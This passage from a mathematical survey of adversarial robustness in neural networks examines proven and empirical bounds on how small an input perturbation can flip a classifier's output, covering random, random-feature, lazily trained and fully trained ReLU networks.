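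For a two-layer ReLU network, Lip(f) is at most the length of the output weight vector (about 1) times the largest singular value of the hidden weight matrix (about 1 + √(m/d)). If m = d, this product is about 2. Since the median of |f(x)| is 0.48, the median safe radius is then about 0.24, compared with a median distance of 0.67 for a linear classifier. If m = 100d, the product is about 11 and the median safe radius falls to about 0.04.

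*Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks* (Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues, 2023) removes this dependence on the width. With the weight variances used here, its theorem bounds Lip(f) by an absolute constant, except with probability exponentially small in min(d, m). The gradient at an input depends only on which neurons are active there. Each neuron is active on a half-space in d dimensions, so far fewer than 2ᵐ sets of active neurons are possible. The proof uses this restriction in Dudley's integral to bound the largest gradient over all inputs. The paper doesn't compute the constant, so the theorem gives the order of the safe radius but not its numerical value.

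Their upper bound for deep networks contains the factor (3√2)^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers. With ten hidden layers this is about 1.9 million, and the guaranteed radius shrinks accordingly. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) shows that most of this loss comes from the method of proof. For networks without biases, the factor is of order √ln(eℓ), or 1.8 at ten hidden layers. The paper proves matching upper and lower bounds, but the width must be at least of order dℓ⁶ ln(eℓ). For ten layers and d = 3,072, that is about 10¹⁰ neurons per layer even if the constant is 1.

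Dirksen and colleagues also treat attacks that limit the change to each pixel. For a typical input whose pixels have magnitude about 1, the safe change per pixel is of order 1/√(d ln(eℓ)). At d = 3,072 and ℓ = 1, this is roughly 2%, again leaving out the constant. For common random biases, their upper bound on the Lipschitz constant contains √ℓ + √ln m in place of √ln(eℓ), but they don't show whether the Lipschitz constant itself is larger.

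### What it costs to use the Gaussian limit

De Palma and colleagues prove their bound for the limiting Gaussian process, using a convergence theorem for finite sets of inputs. To transfer the bound to a finite network, we need the network and the process to be close on the whole ball around x at once.

Suppose we can construct the network and the Gaussian process from the same random draw so that, except with probability κ, they differ by at most η everywhere in the ball. When this holds, if the network changes sign in the ball, the Gaussian process must come within η of zero there. For two-layer ReLU networks, allowing for this difference adds at most about 1.13η + κ to the bound on the probability of a nearby boundary. The first term stays below one percentage point only if η is below 0.009.

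The width this takes depends heavily on the rate of the approximation:

| Assumed error η | Width at which 1.13η reaches 1% |
|---|---|
| 1/√m | about 13,000 |
| m^(−1/8) | about 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1/ln m | about 10⁴⁹ |

These rates are illustrative, with all constants set to 1. The last row represents the slow rates that Eldan, Mikulincer and Schramm obtain in *Non-asymptotic approximations of neural networks by Gaussian processes* for most activations. The other rows represent power rates like those of Favaro, Hanin and colleagues. Even a power rate gives a vacuous bound at d = 3,072 if its constant grows too fast with d.

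A bound on the average squared difference between the network and the Gaussian process over the whole sphere of inputs limits the difference at a typical input, but not at the altered input x′. At d = 3,072, the region within distance 1 of x makes up less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the sphere, so the network could differ completely from the Gaussian process there without noticeably changing the average.

As with the linear classifier, a bound with an additive error is of little use for rare failures. With an error of 1/√m, confirming a failure probability of 10⁻¹² would take 10²⁴ neurons. The direct arguments of Bubeck and colleagues avoid this problem.

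We can prove lower bounds on the distance without the Gaussian approximation. If the output weights are Gaussian and we fix the hidden weights, f is exactly a Gaussian process at every finite width. Replacing ReLU by the identity can only increase the variance of the difference between two outputs. By the Sudakov–Fernique inequality, the largest rise in f within distance r of x is therefore no larger on average than for the linear network with the same weights. For the linear network, this average is at most r for every d and m.

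The Borell–TIS inequality shows that the largest rise seldom exceeds its average by much. Combining this with the distribution of f(x) gives an upper bound on the success probability of any attack on a two-layer ReLU network. None of the papers above states this bound, but each step is a standard inequality with a known constant. The table's first column of probabilities comes from the limiting formula for a gradient step, and the other two are upper bounds for all attacks.

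| Perturbation size ε | Gradient step, limiting formula | Any attack, d = 3,072, infinite width | Any attack, d = m = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0% | 4.3% | 6.6% |
| 0.1 | 8.0% | 8.6% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 41% | 59% |
| 1 | 68% | 72% | 90% |

In very wide networks, an attacker with unlimited computing power therefore gains at most a few percentage points over a single gradient step. At d = m = 3,072, the proven limit is looser because the comparison with a linear network treats every neuron as active when only about half are.

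The same method works for deep networks if we fix every layer except the last and bound how much the earlier layers stretch distances. Dirksen and colleagues prove that in sufficiently wide networks without biases, these layers stretch distances by at most a constant factor, whatever the depth. For a fixed input, the distance to the boundary is therefore typically at least of order 1 at finite width, without the factor √ln(eℓ) that appears in a bound for all inputs at once.

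## Random-feature models with a trained output layer

The theorems on gradient steps assume that the output weights are independent of the hidden weights. A random-feature model keeps the hidden weights w₁, …, wₘ at their random values and fits the output weights to n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), so the fitted weights depend on both the examples and the hidden layer. A short gradient step still changes the output by about s‖∇f(x)‖², but we can no longer find the typical sizes of f(x) and ∇f(x) by adding up terms with independent signs.

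### The fitted weights and the gradient

Let F be the matrix with n rows and m columns whose entries are σ(wⱼ·xᵢ), and let y be the list of labels. Ridge regression minimises ‖Fa − y‖² + λ‖a‖², where λ > 0 penalises large weights. The solution is

a = Fᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y, with K = FFᵀ

If K is invertible, which requires m ≥ n, letting λ tend to zero gives a = FᵀK⁻¹y. This is the shortest weight vector that fits every label exactly, and gradient descent on the squared error converges to it from a start at zero. Writing c = K⁻¹y and differentiating f(x) with respect to the input, we get

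∇f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼσ′(wⱼ·x)wⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢ Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·xᵢ)σ′(wⱼ·x)wⱼ

Each hidden weight vector appears three times in its own term and again inside c.

Gaussian conditioning helps only when there are few examples. Once we fix the inputs that the neurons receive from all n training examples and from x, only the part of each wⱼ perpendicular to those n + 1 vectors is still random. With 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, normally no perpendicular part remains.

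A fresh test input is still random, no matter how training changed the weights. If σ(t) = t, the fitted model is a linear classifier, so a gradient step of size ε fails on exactly a fraction 2(1 − Φ(ε)) of new Gaussian inputs. This holds for all n, m and d and however the output weights are chosen, provided that the gradient isn't zero. Nonlinear activations are harder to analyze, and most of the literature studies other measures of robustness.

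### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy labels too well. They scale inputs to length about 1, which makes Lipschitz constants √d times larger than for inputs of length √d. Let τ² be the average variance of a label given its input, and suppose that a model with p parameters has a mean squared training error of at most τ² − Δ. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry and the parameters are not enormous, then with high probability over the training data

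Lip(f) ≥ C(Δ/τ)√(nd/p)

up to logarithmic factors. A fit with a bounded Lipschitz constant therefore needs about nd parameters, while n are usually enough to fit the labels.

The proof begins with random sign labels and one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, the function concentrates around its mean, so for at least one of the values 1 and −1, the probability that the function takes that value is at most about exp(−d/L²). It therefore fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A union bound over a net of functions multiplies this by the size of the net, which is roughly exponential in p. The result stays small unless L² is at least of order nd/p.

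Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, reproves the law with every constant explicit, though not optimised, so we can put numbers in. For labels between −1 and 1 and standard Gaussian inputs rescaled to length about 1, the bound is

Lip(f) ≥ (Δ/512)√(nd/Q)

where Q is at least p·ln(48/Δ). It holds with probability at least 1 − δ if nΔ² ≥ 4,096·ln(16/δ). With 50,000 examples and δ = 1%, this requires Δ ≥ 0.78, so the labels must be close to coin flips. With Δ = 0.8, d = 3,072 and as many parameters as examples, the bound is at most 0.043. But a function that fits labels of 1 and −1 exactly must rise by 2 between inputs about 1.4 apart, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1.4 anyway. Peter's bound exceeds that value at p = n only when d is above about 3.4 million.

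A random-feature model has p = m trainable parameters, because its hidden layer does not depend on the data. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) gives a lower bound of order Δ√(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, for all two-layer networks with a piecewise-linear activation, however large their weights. For ReLU random-feature models, which are included, the bound is weaker by a factor of about √d because it allows for hidden weights fitted to the data, but it needs no limit on the output weights. It holds at finite sizes with probability at least 1 − δ, with unspecified constants.

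Bubeck and Sellke's law gives only a necessary condition for robustness, and it concerns the Lipschitz constant, which is a function's steepest slope anywhere. They call the relation between training error, Lipschitz constant and robust error on new inputs an open problem.

### Random features stay sensitive at any width

Once m is far above nd, the law says nothing useful about a random-feature model. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, show that such a model can still be sensitive. They measure sensitivity at a test input z by

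S(z) = ‖z‖·‖∇f(z)‖

To first order, a perturbation of length r‖z‖ changes the output by at most r·S(z). A model counts as robust here if S(z) stays bounded as the sizes grow. This standard is demanding, since an untrained ReLU network has S(z) of about 0.7√d, or 39 at d = 3,072.

Their theorem covers minimum-norm solutions for smooth Lipschitz activations with E[σ′(Z)] ≠ 0, where Z is a standard Gaussian. The inputs have length √d and satisfy isoperimetry, and the labels contain independent noise. If m grows faster than both n and d, and n grows more slowly than d^(3/2), all up to logarithms, then S(z) is at least of order n^(1/6), with probability at least

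1 − exp(−c ln²n)

over the training data, the test input and the hidden weights. No increase in m removes this sensitivity.

We can trace the exponent through the proof. For one training example xᵢ, the inner sum in the gradient formula is Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·xᵢ)σ′(wⱼ·z)wⱼ. Bombari and colleagues collect these n vectors, after centring the training features, into an "interaction matrix". Each w has covariance I/d and z is nearly perpendicular to xᵢ, so by Stein's lemma the average of the sum contains the vector (m/d)E[σ′(Z)]²xᵢ, whose length is of order m/√d. The whole matrix therefore has size of order m√(n/d). Dividing by the largest eigenvalue of the centred version of K, which is of order mn/d when n ≥ d, and multiplying by ‖z‖ = √d and the noise level τ gives

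S(z) ≥ constant · τd/√n

The width cancels, and ordinary linear regression gives the same value because the noise in n labels leaves an error of length about τ√(d/n) in the fitted coefficients. The centring step adds an error of order √(n/d), which is smaller than d/√n only if n is well below d^(3/2). At n = d^(3/2), d/√n equals n^(1/6), so the exponent 1/6 describes the least favourable case. When n = d, the sensitivity is at least of order √d, as in an untrained network.

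The theorem gives a convergence rate for the probability, but doesn't specify the constant c in exp(−c ln²n). At n = 60,000, this term is below 10⁻⁵² if c = 1 and about 30% if c = 0.01. The theorem's conditions also describe growth rates. If we read them as inequalities with constant 1, they include m ≥ d ln⁴d and d ≥ ln⁸m, which together require d to be above 10¹³. The theorem is therefore an asymptotic guarantee with a rate, and we can't apply it to a network of known size.

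The experiments look much better than these thresholds suggest. Bombari and colleagues used Gaussian inputs with d = 1,000, between 400 and 1,600 examples, and two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and averaged over 10 trials. With the activation tanh, the sensitivity on Gaussian data levelled off as m grew. With t², for which E[σ′(Z)] = 0, it was much lower and kept falling. The difference also appeared on the image data. (The function t² isn't Lipschitz, so it lies outside the theorem for that reason too.)

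### Even activations and the neural tangent kernel

The same paper contains a positive result for the neural tangent kernel model, which replaces a network by its linear approximation in the weights around their starting values. It stands in for lazy training. The features are the derivatives of the output with respect to the hidden weights, so a network with 2m hidden neurons has p = 2md parameters. For even activations, meaning σ(−t) = σ(t), Bombari and colleagues prove that

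S(z) ≤ constant · ln m · (1 + √(n/m))√(n/m)

with probability at least 1 − n·exp(−c ln²m) − exp(−c ln²n). When n is at most of order m, this is √(nd/p) up to a logarithm, the order of Bubeck and Sellke's lower bound. So about nd parameters are sufficient here as well as necessary.

The theorem also assumes that m is at most of order d. The sensitivity can then stay bounded only if there are fewer training examples than input coordinates. With m = d = 3,072 and the constant set to 1, the bound falls below 1 only when there are fewer than 40 examples.

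A more basic problem with calling this model robust is that its output may barely vary on new inputs. For standard Gaussian inputs, the Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of f(x) by the average of ‖∇f(x)‖². If S is at most 1 at typical inputs, the gradient has length at most about 1/√d, so the outputs on new inputs have a standard deviation of at most about 0.018 at d = 3,072, even though the model fits training labels of size 1. Bubeck and Sellke's example of a smooth fit behaves this way because it places a narrow bump around each training input and is zero elsewhere. By the same inequality, any model whose predictions vary by a constant amount on Gaussian inputs, including the correct one, must have sensitivity of order √d.

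Even when the sensitivity S is small, a small perturbation can flip the sign of the output, because |f(x)| may be just as small. By Gaussian isoperimetry, at most 4.6% of Gaussian inputs to a balanced classifier resist every attack of size 2, regardless of the classifier's sensitivity. This limitation matters less when the data form well-separated clusters, since a smooth function can take different values on different clusters.

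### An exact limit for adversarial training

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, study random-feature models trained to withstand attacks. The inputs are standard Gaussian and the labels are y = β·x + noise, where β has length 1 and the noise has variance τ². The activation is ReLU minus its mean, 1/√(2π). Training chooses the output weights that minimise

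(1/2n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of (yᵢ − f(xᵢ + δᵢ))²

The authors evaluate the result by its adversarial risk, the average of the largest squared error within distance ε of a new input.

In the proportional limit, n, m and d all tend to infinity while m/d and n/d approach fixed positive numbers. For example, a model with d = 100, n = 300 and m = 600 corresponds to the limit with m/d = 6 and n/d = 3. Keeping the ratios fixed preserves the effect of having too few or too many features, which would disappear if m tended to infinity first.

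In this limit the adversarial risk converges in probability to a number that depends only on the two ratios, ε and τ². We can write it as

M² + 2√(2/π)εMG + ε²G²

where M² is the mean squared error without an attack and G is the limiting length of the gradient. To find M and G, one solves an optimisation problem over five numbers, which a computer does quickly.

The proof has four steps:

1. Within distance ε of a typical input, few ReLU neurons switch, so the worst error is |y − f(x)| + ε‖∇f(x)‖ plus a small remainder.
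2. The gradient has nearly the same length at almost all training inputs.
3. The nonlinear part of each feature acts like independent Gaussian noise, so a linear model with noisy features has the same limiting risk.
4. The convex Gaussian min-max theorem, a comparison inequality for Gaussian processes, reduces the training problem for that linear model to the five-number problem.

The theorem gives an exact limit but no error bound at any finite size, and the error terms in the proof shrink too slowly to provide a useful one. The remainder in the first step is of order ln d/d^(1/6). If the constant is 1, this is about 2.1 at d = 3,072 and reaches 1% only near d = 2 × 10²². In the second step, the share of exceptional training inputs is bounded by a multiple of 1/√(ln d − 2 ln ln d), which is 51% at d = 3,072 and falls below 1% only when d has more than 4,000 digits. The proof also adds a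 small penalty on the weights and removes it only after d has gone to infinity, with no rate for that step.

In simulations with d = 100, n = 300 and τ² = 0.5, the average risk after gradient descent was close to the predicted curves. (The paper reports 100 trials per point in one place and 20 in another.) These simulations are the only evidence that the limit is useful at this size, and they don't show how the error changes with d.

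For larger ε, Hassani and Javanmard find that adding features mostly increases the risk. With n/d = 3 and ε ≥ 1, the trained model does worse at every width than a model that always outputs zero. This is partly because the perturbations are so large. A perturbation of length 1 can change β·x by 1, as much as its standard deviation. At ε = 1 and τ² = 0.5, the zero model has a risk of 1.5, and no multiple of the true function β·x gets below 1.499, so almost anything the model learns raises its risk. Their results for small perturbations are stronger evidence that extra features hurt. At ε = 0.1 with 100 or more examples per dimension, the risk in one of their noise settings rises over the whole range of widths. However, the labels are linear, so the nonlinear part of the features can fit only noise. Extra features might help if the target were nonlinear.

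### Average robust error and the failure of one attack

The adversarial risk averages a squared error over inputs, while a failure probability counts the inputs whose sign survives an attack. The two can move independently. Consider the linear model b·(β·x) with ε = 1 and τ² = 0.5:

| Multiple b | Adversarial risk | Share of inputs on which a gradient step fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.63 | 31.7% |
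| 0.5 | 1.69 | 31.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 31.7% |

Shrinking the model reduces the damage to the squared error but has no effect on when the sign flips.

Peter reports a result closer to attacks on classifiers, in which von Berg and colleagues (2026) bound the average distance to the decision boundary for a classifier that fits n samples and comes from a finite class of size exp(p), with p ≥ n. For inputs of length √d, that distance is at most of order p/n. An average distance isn't a failure probability either, because a few very distant inputs can raise it.

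We can get a limiting failure probability from Hassani and Javanmard's approximations, although they don't state one. Let A be the squared length of Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ and B the sum of the aⱼ². If no output weight dominates and the weights nearly sum to zero on the scale their proof requires, the output at a new input is approximately Gaussian with variance

V = A/4 + (1/4 − 1/(2π))B

and the squared length of the gradient is approximately G² = A/4 + B/4. Since f is nearly linear within distance ε, a gradient step fails with limiting probability 2(1 − Φ(εG/√V)). As G² is never smaller than V, this is at most 2(1 − Φ(ε)), the value for a linear classifier.

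At ε = 2, the attack flips the output's sign on at least 95.4% of new inputs in the limit, even if the model was adversarially trained. Training can change the sizes of the output and the gradient together, but it can't raise the ratio of output to gradient size above that of a linear model. This conclusion also lacks a convergence rate, and it depends on Gaussian inputs.

### What is proved at a finite size

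Explicit bounds exist for random-feature regression without an attack. *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* (2026) bounds the error from label noise with probability at least 1 − 9η over the features and samples, once both are numerous enough. An adversarial version would also have to control the gradient at new inputs.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) attacked random-feature classifiers on three image datasets of clothing, Japanese characters and digits. For features that approximate a Gaussian kernel, robust accuracy (the share of test images classified correctly under attack) was low with few features and rose steadily as the number grew. Yadav and colleagues argue that this calls into question, in practice, Hassani and Javanmard's conclusion that extra features hurt robustness.

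The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the classifiers were trained normally rather than adversarially, on images rather than Gaussian vectors, and were judged by robust accuracy rather than squared error. Classifiers with too few features were also less accurate on unaltered images, so part of the gain from adding features may be better classification in general. The experiments also don't refute the theorem of Bombari and colleagues, which allows sensitivity to fall with m before it levels off.

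The table lists what each work establishes.

| Work | Quantity | Finite-size result |
|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Lipschitz constant of any close fit | proved, some constants unspecified |
| Peter | the same | proved, all constants explicit |
| Shmalo | the same, for two-layer piecewise-linear networks | proved, constants unspecified |
| Bombari and colleagues | sensitivity at a new input | rate for the probability, no size threshold; simulations |
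| Hassani and Javanmard | adversarial risk | simulated only |
| *On the Optimality of Random Features under General Conditions* | error from label noise, without an attack | proved |
| Yadav and colleagues | robust accuracy | measured only |

None of these works bounds the probability that a gradient step fails on a trained random-feature model of given size. Measuring that probability also takes care, because the result can depend on how the attack computes the gradient. When Yadav and colleagues used features that approximate a Laplacian kernel, attacks based on exact gradients often failed, while an attack that estimates the gradient from the outputs at randomly perturbed inputs succeeded much more often. The hidden weights of these models come from a heavy-tailed distribution, and the largest weights make the output oscillate so quickly that the gradient at a point poorly predicts how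 the output behaves even a short distance away.

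## Networks whose weights have all been trained

In most networks in use, training changes every layer, so all the weights depend on the training data and a theorem about random weights does not apply. Training also enlarges |f(x)| at the training points, because the usual losses keep falling as the output grows in the correct direction. Adversarial training targets robustness directly by fitting the network to attacked inputs.

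### Output size relative to gradient length

Montanari and Wu start from a linear approximation, in which a gradient step flips the sign of f(x) once its length exceeds |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖. Scaling f by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so the perturbation has to be longer only if |f(x)| grows by a larger factor than ‖∇f(x)‖.

This can easily happen with a linear classifier. Suppose the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is yμ plus standard Gaussian noise, where μ has length r. If training finds the classifier f(x) = μ·x, the ratio |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ has the distribution of |r + Z|, where Z is a standard Gaussian. The column r = 0 represents weights unrelated to the data.

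| Length r of the class mean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 50% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% | 99.997% |
| Gradient step of size 2 fails | 4.6% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |

For random weights, the bound 2 exp(−ε²/2) limits the failure probability to 27% at ε = 2, in every dimension. The trained classifier's failure probability exceeds this bound at r = 2. At d = 3,072 the input has length 55, so a class mean of length 3 is about 5% as long. Even a slight alignment between the weights and the data can invalidate the bound, so a theorem about trained networks must replace the assumption that the two are independent.

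### Lazy training

In lazy training, the weights stay close to their random initial values. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights ±1/√m. Training may move each hidden weight vector only far enough to change its neuron's input by at most C₀/√m, for some constant C₀.

This restriction limits how much training can change the two parts of the ratio, the output and the gradient. The output is a sum of m terms with weights of size 1/√m, so it changes by at most C₀. A neuron can switch on or off at x only if its original input was within C₀/√m of zero. With C₀ = 10 and 100,000 neurons, about 2,500 neurons meet this condition, and the other 97.5% contribute to the gradient much as before. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient also stays nearly constant along the attack by extending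 the net argument of Bubeck and colleagues to changes in both the input and the weights.

The theorem applies to an input x chosen before the starting weights are drawn. With probability at least 1 − γ over that draw, one gradient step flips the sign of the output for every network in the allowed region. For fixed γ and C₀, the perturbation size stays below a constant, while the input has length √d. Because the result holds for all these networks simultaneously, it applies however training picks one of them, even if the training set contains x or the method is adversarial training.

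The width must be at least a constant times log(1/γ), at least d^2.4, and at most a constant times exp(d^0.24). If we set the last constant to 1, no width satisfies all three conditions in dimensions up to about 3 million, and higher dimensions require more than 10¹⁵ neurons. The proof's bound on |f(x)| is also loose, at 2√ln(2/γ) + C₀. For γ = 1% and C₀ = 10 this is 14.6, and with a gradient of length 0.7 the attack would need a step of length 21, or 74% of the length of a 784-pixel image. The bound is non-asymptotic in form, but we can't use it for networks of the size in the paper's experiments.

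A corollary extends the theorem from one input to most inputs. For any distribution of inputs on the sphere, with probability at least 1 − 10γ, every network in the region makes an error within the allowed distance of at least 90% of inputs. The proof again uses Markov's inequality. With γ = 1%, the guarantee may fail for up to one random start in ten.

Wang and colleagues compare this result with a 2019 theorem by Gao and colleagues, who proved that adversarial training of very wide networks reaches nearly the lowest possible robust training loss. The theorem assumes that a robust network exists near the starting point. The new result suggests that no such network exists in lazy training, in which case the lowest possible loss is high.

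### How the distance scales in lazily trained networks

Wang and colleagues used images of the digits 0 and 1, resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. They stopped training whenever a weight vector left the allowed region, and every network still had a test error below 1%. The smallest gradient step that changed the classification, relative to the input's norm, fell roughly as 1/√d, where d is the number of pixels. De Palma and colleagues measured the same scaling on untrained networks.

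The task does not force this decline, because it can be avoided by a classifier that lazy training does not produce. Suppose we apply a classifier for 14 by 14 images to 28 by 28 images by first averaging each 2 by 2 block. Averaging halves the length of an image that varies little within blocks, and it shortens any perturbation by at least half. The combined classifier therefore tolerates about the same relative perturbation at d = 784 as the original did at d = 196, whereas under the 1/√d rule it would tolerate half as much.

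Wang and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, projecting the weights back into the region after each update. They attacked these networks with projected gradient descent, which takes many gradient steps and returns to within the allowed distance after each one. With m = 1,000 and C₀ = 10, accuracy under attack fell to zero when ε was slightly above 5. In another test, with d = 784 and ε = 5.6, adversarially trained networks resisted this attack completely once the weights could move slightly further than 25/√m in the paper's units.

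At m = 1,000, that distance is less than 3% of the length of a weight vector, but it can change the input to a neuron by 0.79, and such an input typically has size 1. These networks have therefore left the lazy regime in the sense that matters for the proof.

### Attack directions that share a component

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, ask what the perturbations for many inputs have in common. They take n labelled inputs, compute for each one the gradient step that raises the loss, and attach the input's true label to it. For a random two-layer ReLU network, a single linear classifier then assigns the correct label to all n perturbations with probability at least

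1 − 3Cn(exp(−c₁d) + exp(−c₂m))

with unspecified positive constants.

The classifier uses the vector u = Σ aᵢwᵢ, which Bubeck and colleagues also used for their universal perturbation. Its inner product with the gradient at any fixed input is about 1/2, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 at d = m = 3,072. The gradients at different inputs therefore all have a positive component along u, and the label determines whether the attack adds or subtracts it. Chebyshev's inequality only shows that the probability of an exception at any one input is at most roughly 0.3%. This is too weak to rule out exceptions among 50,000 inputs, so Zhang and colleagues prove the exponential bound by Gaussian conditioning.

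The theorem extends to lazily trained networks because training changes this inner product very little. The proof bounds one of the changes by 1/ln m, where m is the number of neurons. This bound must be smaller than the guaranteed inner product, 1/32, so the argument works only for networks with more than e³² ≈ 8 × 10¹³ neurons.

Adversarial perturbations can be linearly separable even when the attack fails, because separability concerns their direction, whereas success also depends on |f(x)|. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a deep convolutional network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. With a small learning rate, a linear model could label the perturbations perfectly throughout training. With a learning rate 100 times larger, which moves the weights far from their starting values, the perturbations were less separable. But they were easier to separate for an adversarially trained network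 than for a normally trained one, even though adversarial training is meant to make such perturbations fail.

### The limit of training with gradient flow

Outside the lazy regime, the final weights may have little to do with the random start. The theory then relies on the implicit bias of training, its tendency to select certain solutions among the many that fit the data. Suppose that we train a two-layer ReLU network by gradient flow on its weights, with the logistic or exponential loss, and that at some point it classifies every training example correctly. Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, proved that the weights then grow without limit while their direction approaches a stationary point of the problem

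minimise ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

where θ is the list of all weights and biases. At such a point, each hidden weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs. This formula takes over the role of the Gaussian distribution.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, apply it to n training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular. If p is the largest absolute inner product between two of them, they require

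n ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1))

and assume that each label has at least a share c of the examples. For every network that satisfies the stationarity conditions, adding or subtracting a single vector z = ηΣyᵢxᵢ, with a suitable η > 0, flips the output at every training input. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/n)/c.

The network's width and starting point do not appear in the theorem. There is also no failure probability, because the attack always succeeds on a dataset that meets the conditions. Probability matters only for whether a random dataset meets them. For uniformly random inputs, the number of training examples n can be of order √d, up to a logarithmic factor. Since p is then a few times √d, the condition allows about eight training examples at d = 3,072 and about forty at d = 150,528.

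Vardi and colleagues also prove that a robust network exists for such data, and an example shows why training doesn't find it. The example has d perpendicular inputs of length √d, half with each label. A robust network can have one neuron per input, with a bias of −1 that keeps the neuron off at all the other inputs. Changing its answer takes a perturbation of length at least about √d/2, or 28 at d = 3,072. Another network drops the biases and halves the hidden weights. It gives the same outputs on the training inputs with much smaller parameters, but each neuron is exactly at its threshold at every other input. A perturbation of length 2√2 ≈ 2.8 switches on all the neurons for the opposite label and flips the sign of the output.

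Training therefore enlarges the margin measured as the output relative to the size of the parameters, but robustness depends on the output relative to the input gradient along the whole path of the attack. The two measures are equivalent for a linear classifier without a bias, but they can conflict for a ReLU network.

The experiments went well beyond the theorem's limit on n. With d between 100 and 1,000 and up to d^1.5 random examples, at least 92% of the examples had outputs within 10% of the smallest margin after training. A single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped all of them. Widths from 100 to 8,000 gave almost the same result. However, the labels were random and training continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, so these results concern memorised examples very late in training.

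### Clustered data and new test inputs

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove a similar theorem for new inputs. The data form k Gaussian clusters, each with one label, whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. The noise has standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate. Training again converges to a stationary point of the margin problem, and the resulting network classifies new inputs accurately. But perturbing these inputs by a single vector of length at most a constant times √(d/k)/c flips their predicted labels, where c is now the smaller of the two labels' shares of the clusters. The same vector works for every network that training might reach, which matches the observation that attacks often transfer between networks.

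With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets, the attack fails on at most a share q of new inputs if n ≥ k ln²d and

n ≤ min(√(δ/3)·exp(d/32), (√δ/3)·d^(ln(d)/4), (q/4)·d^(ln(d)/2))

A further condition on δ is very mild. This bound contains no unknown constants. At d = 3,072, with 50,000 training examples and δ = 1%, it gives a failure rate of q ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁹.

The remaining assumptions take away most of the value of this number. Frei and colleagues require

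k(M + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10

where M is the largest absolute inner product between two centres. With σ = 1 and perpendicular centres, even two clusters need about 1.4 million input coordinates. With σ = 1/√d, which makes each cluster tiny compared with its distance from the others, d = 3,072 allows nine clusters. The expression √(d/k)/c is then about 42, or 75% of the input's length, before we multiply by the unspecified constant. So the theorem guarantees with near certainty that a large perturbation works.

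The theorem is informative when there are many clusters. Frei and colleagues construct a network that is robust to perturbations of length √d/8 when d is large enough. If the theorem's unspecified constant is 1 and the labels are balanced, the attack it guarantees on trained networks is shorter than √d/8 only when there are more than 256 clusters. Having that many clusters requires d above about 120,000, even with tiny noise.

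The gap arises because the robust network has a separate neuron for each cluster, so near any input it reacts to only one direction. The trained network reacts to the directions of all k clusters, much as a linear classifier would. *Feature Averaging* (2024) attributes non-robustness to a closely related bias of gradient descent and shows that supervision more detailed than class labels improves robustness, which suggests that the bias depends on the training task as well as the algorithm.

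### Directions that training never touches

Weights can stay random in some directions even after full training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, assume that all data lie in a subspace of dimension d − ℓ and train only the hidden layer. Every update to a hidden weight vector is a combination of training inputs, so it lies in the same subspace. The components of the weights in the other ℓ directions therefore keep their starting values however long training lasts. These components also have no effect on training, so they keep their initial Gaussian distribution even when we condition on the whole course of training.

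At a data point x where half the neurons are active, the gradient in these untouched directions typically has length √(ℓ/(2d)). If ℓ is close to d, this is about 0.7, as in an untrained network. To first order, a perturbation outside the data subspace must therefore have length about 1.4|f(x)| to change the sign of the output, and training makes the network more robust to such perturbations only by enlarging |f(x)|. Melamed and colleagues argue that the outputs at the training points with the smallest margin grow at most to order ln²d before training effectively stops. For very large d, ln²d is far below √d, but it is larger than √d for every dimension from 5 to about 5,500.

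Their main theorem has explicit constants. It applies if ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) ln(m²d), and it guarantees a successful perturbation of length at most

8√2·|f(x)|·(m/m′)·√(d/ℓ)

with probability at least 1 − 5(m·exp(−ℓ/16) + 1/√d) over the starting weights. Here m′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights have the opposite sign to f(x). The perturbation follows the direction u again, after we remove its component in the data subspace.

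Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. If the images lay exactly in those directions, ℓ would be 2,856. The theorem would then cover at most eight hidden neurons, with a failure probability of up to 9%. If two of the eight count towards m′, the perturbation can be as long as 47|f(x)|, while the input has length 55. The term 5/√d alone keeps the guarantee below 99% until d reaches 250,000.

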